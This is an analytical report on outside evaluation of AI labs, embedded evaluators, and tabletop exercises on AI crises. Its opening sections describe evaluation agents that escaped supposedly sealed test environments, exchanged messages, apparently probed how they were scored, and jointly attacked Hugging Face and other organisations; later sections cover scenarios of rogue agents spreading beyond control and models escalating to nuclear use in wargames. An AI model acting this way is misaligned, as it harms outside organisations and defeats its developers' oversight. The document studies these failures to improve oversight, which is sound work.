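Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 severely tested these reviews. AI agents got into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that the companies had believed were isolated.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, during a test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

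In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. So at least two assumptions had failed: that the test was closed to the outside world, and that the agents could not work together.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. METR was later investigating those incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

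No reviewer appears to have publicly questioned before the incidents whether the test environments were sealed. METR's 2025 checklist covered whether anything might make the test results misleading, but not whether the tests themselves could harm outsiders. Two of the nine dangers in the pilot concerned models operating without their developer's control. METR accepted that the risk from both was low for Opus 4, and the later incidents do not disprove that judgment because they involved much more capable models. However, they do show that a review can be right about a model and still leave an assumption about the test environment unexamined.

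A shared blind spot is a plausible explanation. Outside evaluators rely on the same kind of isolation in their own tests, so they may be less inclined to ask for proof of it. A network engineer or an insurer might have asked sooner. People can also easily be confident about one test and forget how many there are. If each of 1,000 test environments independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

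Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, though it had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Earlier access would have helped only if someone had used it to examine the test environment as well as the model.

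Later events have strengthened the case for METR's advice to document incidents. Anthropic's earliest cases went unreported for more than three months, and a systematic search might have found them sooner. The number of incidents at OpenAI is now in dispute. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which reported the state's lawsuit in November. No court has ruled on the claim, but reviewers can ask to see a company's incident log without waiting for a ruling.

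### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, after the incidents had become public, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's development from inside the company, instead of receiving a finished model or document.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

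OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the main placements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
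| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Covers agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

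It is too early to judge these placements by their findings. METR's November assessments of Anthropic began under an earlier arrangement, and Transluce did not expect to start its six weeks at OpenAI until early December.

The terms for OpenAI's outside assessors already differ from what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another research group, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other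 staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. That conclusion is fair for the first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Payment and dependence

METR and Transluce refuse payment for this work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but like the British Taskforce they still rely on the companies' goodwill. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and computing credits, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their reviewers. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, which lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest but could also let it exclude a critic.

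Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company under review or depending on it. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose valuable business by offending Anthropic. If evaluators need more money than charities can supply, an industry levy distributed by a separate body would be a better source than the company under review.

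### Access to employees

Employees can point out questions that outside reviewers have forgotten to ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators, and the company could reassure them by publishing clear rules on what they may discuss.

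Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of an employee's mistake or a rumour. But interviews are most valuable when they contradict management, which is when management has the least incentive to confirm what employees said. It can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm information and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

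### The power to publish or delay

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is at the third level, which adds employee-like access. It can publicly challenge redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

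The companies had sought more control than this. Reuters reported in October that both had wanted significant power over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had then become more flexible. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to hide it merely because it is unfavourable.

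Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. This is a useful safeguard, and it gives the committee a role like the board's in the mining licence example. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so the public must trust it to act on the findings.

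The announced terms let evaluators inspect and publish, but not delay a release. There is a good case for leaving that decision with management, because evaluators also make mistakes and would face intense pressure if billions of dollars depended on their consent. But a review that appears after the release can improve only later decisions. A company could leave the decision with management and still promise to answer the reviewers' significant findings in writing before it releases a model.

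### Auditing controls and auditing reasoning

The September White House accord encourages its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the accord, under which it says it has committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls".

That wording could mean that the auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, such as by running every test it had promised, or that the auditor judges whether those tests could support management's conclusion. In the summer of 2026, an auditor checking only compliance might have confirmed that a company had completed all its cybersecurity tests without asking whether the tests were sealed. Compliance is the more natural reading because the accord emphasizes internal controls, although a company could ask its auditor to do both.

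Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a way for outside review to cover a developer's reasoning. The developer states its safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI applies this method to four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not done so during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

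Evidence could prove any of these claims wrong, so they are better subjects for a red team than a general promise of safety. But a list agreed with the company can leave out the belief that most needs testing. The four claims don't include the assumption that the test environments are sealed, even though that assumption had failed only months before. Evaluators should be able to add claims of their own, as METR did with its checklist in 2025, and to publish any that the company refuses to let them test.

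## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

Outside evaluators try to find out whether an AI system could escape its developer's control. A tabletop exercise can start after the escape, with participants working out what a government would do next. RAND has asked people to play senior American officials in a sudden crisis. In Intelligence Rising, teams competed over several imaginary years to build advanced AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rehearsed security incidents with companies that might have to deal with them.

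### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Ten to 16 people take part for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and each participant represents a department but may interpret the role freely. The participants hear a briefing, question an expert, discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

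In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, are taking over factories, and do not communicate.

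The four groups had 50 members, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior. A notetaker recorded each discussion. RAND then searched the notes for the questions that decisions had depended on, and for the capabilities and plans that participants wished they had.

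Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the series' first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, drew on ten sessions with 119 participants for a scenario in which an AI-designed virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is slower and more like a board game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games had eight to 12 players.

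Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. Once all the teams have committed to their choices, the facilitator works out the results using dice and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research moves along a fixed "technology tree" towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

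In 39 of the games, at least some players worked on AI or were training to. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and most of the other groups heard about the game by word of mouth.

Facilitators completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, the three main facilitators each listed what they had learned, using the completed forms to jog their memories, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group their answers. The three facilitators had also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge these limits, but their conclusions still rest more on their recollections as experienced facilitators than on data.

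### CISA's exercises with companies

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA announced the next day that the four-hour exercise had brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants thought that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from a typical hack. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second exercise. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined.

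These participants acted as themselves, working through how their own organisations would respond and what they would tell each other. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, attackers in the first scenario used AI to write deceptive emails and tricked an employee into downloading a malicious AI model. CISA published its scenario material for others to use. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice to water companies, describes three modules with new events, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes".

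Writing down beforehand what organisers hope participants will say suits training better than testing. Organisers who do this may steer the discussion towards those answers and see unexpected ones as digressions.

### Who can act, and against whom

RAND's participants could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the attacker was an AI agent that had escaped control, they wanted China's help to stop it from spreading. A government could hardly do both at once. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centres and protecting military communications.

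All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted the government could do it. Participants did not know which systems were vulnerable or how to disconnect them safely. Private companies own most of this equipment, and some of it comes from abroad, so officials would need the cooperation of firms they had never dealt with. Some participants proposed physical off switches, because an agent that controlled a robot's software might ignore an electronic command.

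Authority was also a problem in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the participants' own government had funded its developer. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also could not independently judge the model's risks and relied on what the developer told them. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

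In Intelligence Rising, when the American government formed a partnership with AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced system, and the government's role was to protect them. No team in any of the 43 games delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice and some teams had spent much of the game telling others how important safety was.

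The exercises differ most on whether rivals would cooperate. All of RAND's groups considered China's help vital against a rogue agent and wanted a private communication channel in place beforehand. But nobody played China, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would refuse or demand concessions over Taiwan in return. Intelligence Rising did have a Chinese team, and few of its games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, at least one team usually tried to cheat, which suggests that the cooperation RAND's groups wanted might be hard to get.

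### Effects of the script, the facilitators and the players

A finding that recurs in many sessions may reflect how the world works or something all the sessions had in common. The table gives four examples.

| Finding | Sessions | Another possible explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials need to identify the attacker quickly | All four of Robot Insurgency | The script hid the attacker in the first turn | Reveal the attacker at once to half the groups |
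| Governments act too late | Most games of Intelligence Rising | The rules let companies race ahead unless governments acted early | Give governments more actions per turn |
| China is steadier than the United States on safety | A recurring pattern in Intelligence Rising | Only the American team faced elections, and most players were Western | Recruit specialists on Chinese politics |
| Governments depend on companies for technical knowledge | RAND's American and European exercises | RAND used the same method in both | Have another organisation design a test |

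The need to identify the attacker came up among both officials and junior analysts, so it probably doesn't depend on who was playing. It may still depend on the script. RAND plans to let some future groups identify the attacker quickly, which would be a good test if there were enough groups. With eight groups, for example, three of the four without this ability might recommend a military alert, compared with one of the four with it. If the ability made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would still arise by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

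The finding that governments respond late is weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they deliberately designed the game so that companies would create problems for governments to catch up with. They have reasonable historical grounds for this, such as the slow regulation of cars and social media, but the evidence for the finding comes mostly from that history rather than from the games.

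The game's conclusions about China depend heavily on who is playing. Many players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The facilitators also judged that changes from a Democratic to a Republican president usually ended badly for the world, though this may mostly reflect how players who cared about AI risk imagined Republicans. Over the years, the facilitators themselves became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, as long as Western states kept their autonomy. This change of mind is a poor basis for policy, because it was largely British, American and European players who decided how China behaved in the game.

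The facilitators may also have increased cheating. After an agreement, they could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or defect, which presented cheating as an option to some players who might not have thought of it. Players who know the game is about to end also have less to fear from breaking a promise, because nobody can retaliate afterwards, whereas governments in a real race would not know which turn was the last.

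RAND's record-keeping has a similar effect. Its notetakers looked for capabilities and plans that participants wanted, and the report lists seven main capabilities and five plans, none of which participants had to pay for. If each group had received a budget for only two, the choices would have been more useful to an official deciding what to buy.

### Why a game gives no probability

The chance of an outcome that can happen only in a certain scenario is:

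P(outcome) = P(scenario) × P(outcome if the scenario happens)

RAND's sessions provide evidence only about the last term, because the organisers had already decided that the scenario happens. All four groups thought they would need China's help. If the groups were a random sample of the committees that might face such a crisis, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that would agree would run from about 40 to 100 per cent. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

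In Intelligence Rising, the designers also supplied some of the probabilities. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system makes the story end badly. Suppose each system has a one in three chance of being unsafe. With two teams, the chance of a bad ending is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent, and with three it is about 70 per cent. Playing a thousand games would measure these figures precisely, but they would still be the designers' assumptions. One assumption, built into the separate rolls, is that the systems fail independently, but companies that copied the same safety method might all succeed or all fail.

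A game can disprove a claim that something will never happen. If a plan assumes that no company aware of the dangers would deploy an unsafe system under pressure, a single game in which well-informed players do so is a reason to doubt that assumption. It shows that people can reach that decision through steps that each seem sensible. But the game is not evidence that the technology works as described. RAND's script states that AI agents can spread through the world's computers, and no choice the participants make can test that.

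The script of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than its designers expected, partly to shake players' confidence, and the faster pace proved closer to the truth. But the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while much smaller firms such as OpenAI were producing many of the best models. Anyone can now check these assumptions against known dates and products, as Green could check his role-plays against conflicts that had ended, but nobody can yet check the game's endings.

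### From the exercises to CISA's playbook

CISA's exercises have the clearest link to a published result. In January 2025 the agency released its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with it. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said the participants' insights had shaped the final version (CISA's press release).

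CISA was already planning a playbook and used the exercises to help develop it, so they did not prompt the playbook, but they could have changed its contents. Outsiders could have judged how much if CISA had published the draft beside the final text and noted which changes came from the second exercise. The arrangement was still better than the one after Exercise Cygnus, when the lessons went to a board that stopped meeting, because CISA knew before the first session which document the findings would go into and who would write it.

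The playbook's voluntary approach helps only companies that know they have had an incident and want to report it. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 showed how long it can take a company to reach that point. By October the Super Intelligence Force was designing a new warning system for AI laboratories, which suggests officials did not consider the existing arrangements sufficient. The playbook may have worked well for smaller incidents that never became public.

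There is less sign of uptake from the other exercises. Smith and colleagues name no policy that changed after Robot Insurgency, though some participants were serving officials who may have taken ideas back to their departments. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw players change their beliefs about AI, sometimes a great deal, but these were impressions formed during and just after the games, and a separate study using surveys and interviews was still to come. Changing players' beliefs is also only useful if the new beliefs are better founded, which is hard to establish when the game supplied the reasons for them.

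### How much they foresaw of summer 2026

RAND published the Robot Insurgency report in October 2025, nine months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Several features of the scenario came true on a much smaller scale. AI agents carried out a cyberattack, and the victim did not learn who was behind it until about a week later. The similar delay in the scenario is a coincidence, since the scriptwriters needed some interval between their two turns.

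The participants showed more impressive foresight. They wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on someone's orders, and they expected to need information from AI laboratories and the owners of the affected networks. In July the developer's own investigation identified the source, and a government that had spent the first week looking for a foreign enemy would have been mistaken.

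But the scenario omitted the most useful detail, that the agents would come from a company's own safety test. If the script had begun inside an AI laboratory, participants might have asked who was responsible for checking that the test was sealed. Robot Insurgency started after control had failed and focused on the response, so it offered little on prevention. Some RAND sessions end with a discussion of what could have been done earlier, which deserves more than the last few minutes of a two-hour meeting.

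The European report came out on 1 July 2026, ten days before the attack began. It described criminals misusing a model, which is a different danger from agents acting on their own, but its warning that governments would depend on the developer's account proved relevant within weeks. In CISA's first scenario, people attacked a company through an AI model, so it did not include the accidental origin or the cooperation among agents that made the real attack so unusual.

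With nine scenarios and hundreds of sessions, RAND was likely to describe something that resembled a later event, so the exercises shouldn't get too much credit for a match. Organisers could test them more fairly by publishing, before each year begins, a short list of the assumptions they expect to fail, and then counting both hits and misses.

### Language models as players

Assembling a dozen senior officials is difficult, but language models can play the same scenario thousands of times in a day. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models simulated such teams.

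The models' overall responses were broadly similar to the experts', with significant differences in particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model used and the wording of its instructions. When a model first wrote out a discussion among its imaginary players, the players agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result.

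A simulated team whose pacifists and sociopaths recommend the same thing is a seriously flawed substitute for a committee, because a tabletop exercise is meant largely to bring out disagreement among the members.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

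Running a model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of what that model does, but every run shares the model's blind spots. Model runs are probably most useful for preparing an exercise. RAND could have models play Robot Insurgency with and without a named attacker, or with different lists of options, to see which details of the script change their recommendations most. It could then use its scarce sessions with officials to test those details.

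A language model could also play a role that people are poorly suited to, such as a rogue AI agent. In Robot Insurgency, nobody played the rogue agents, and participants complained that they didn't understand the agents' motives or know how to communicate with them. A model with a goal and a set of permitted moves would at least give them an opponent that could react. It might behave quite unlike a real escaped agent, so the organisers would have to treat its choices as another assumption in the script.
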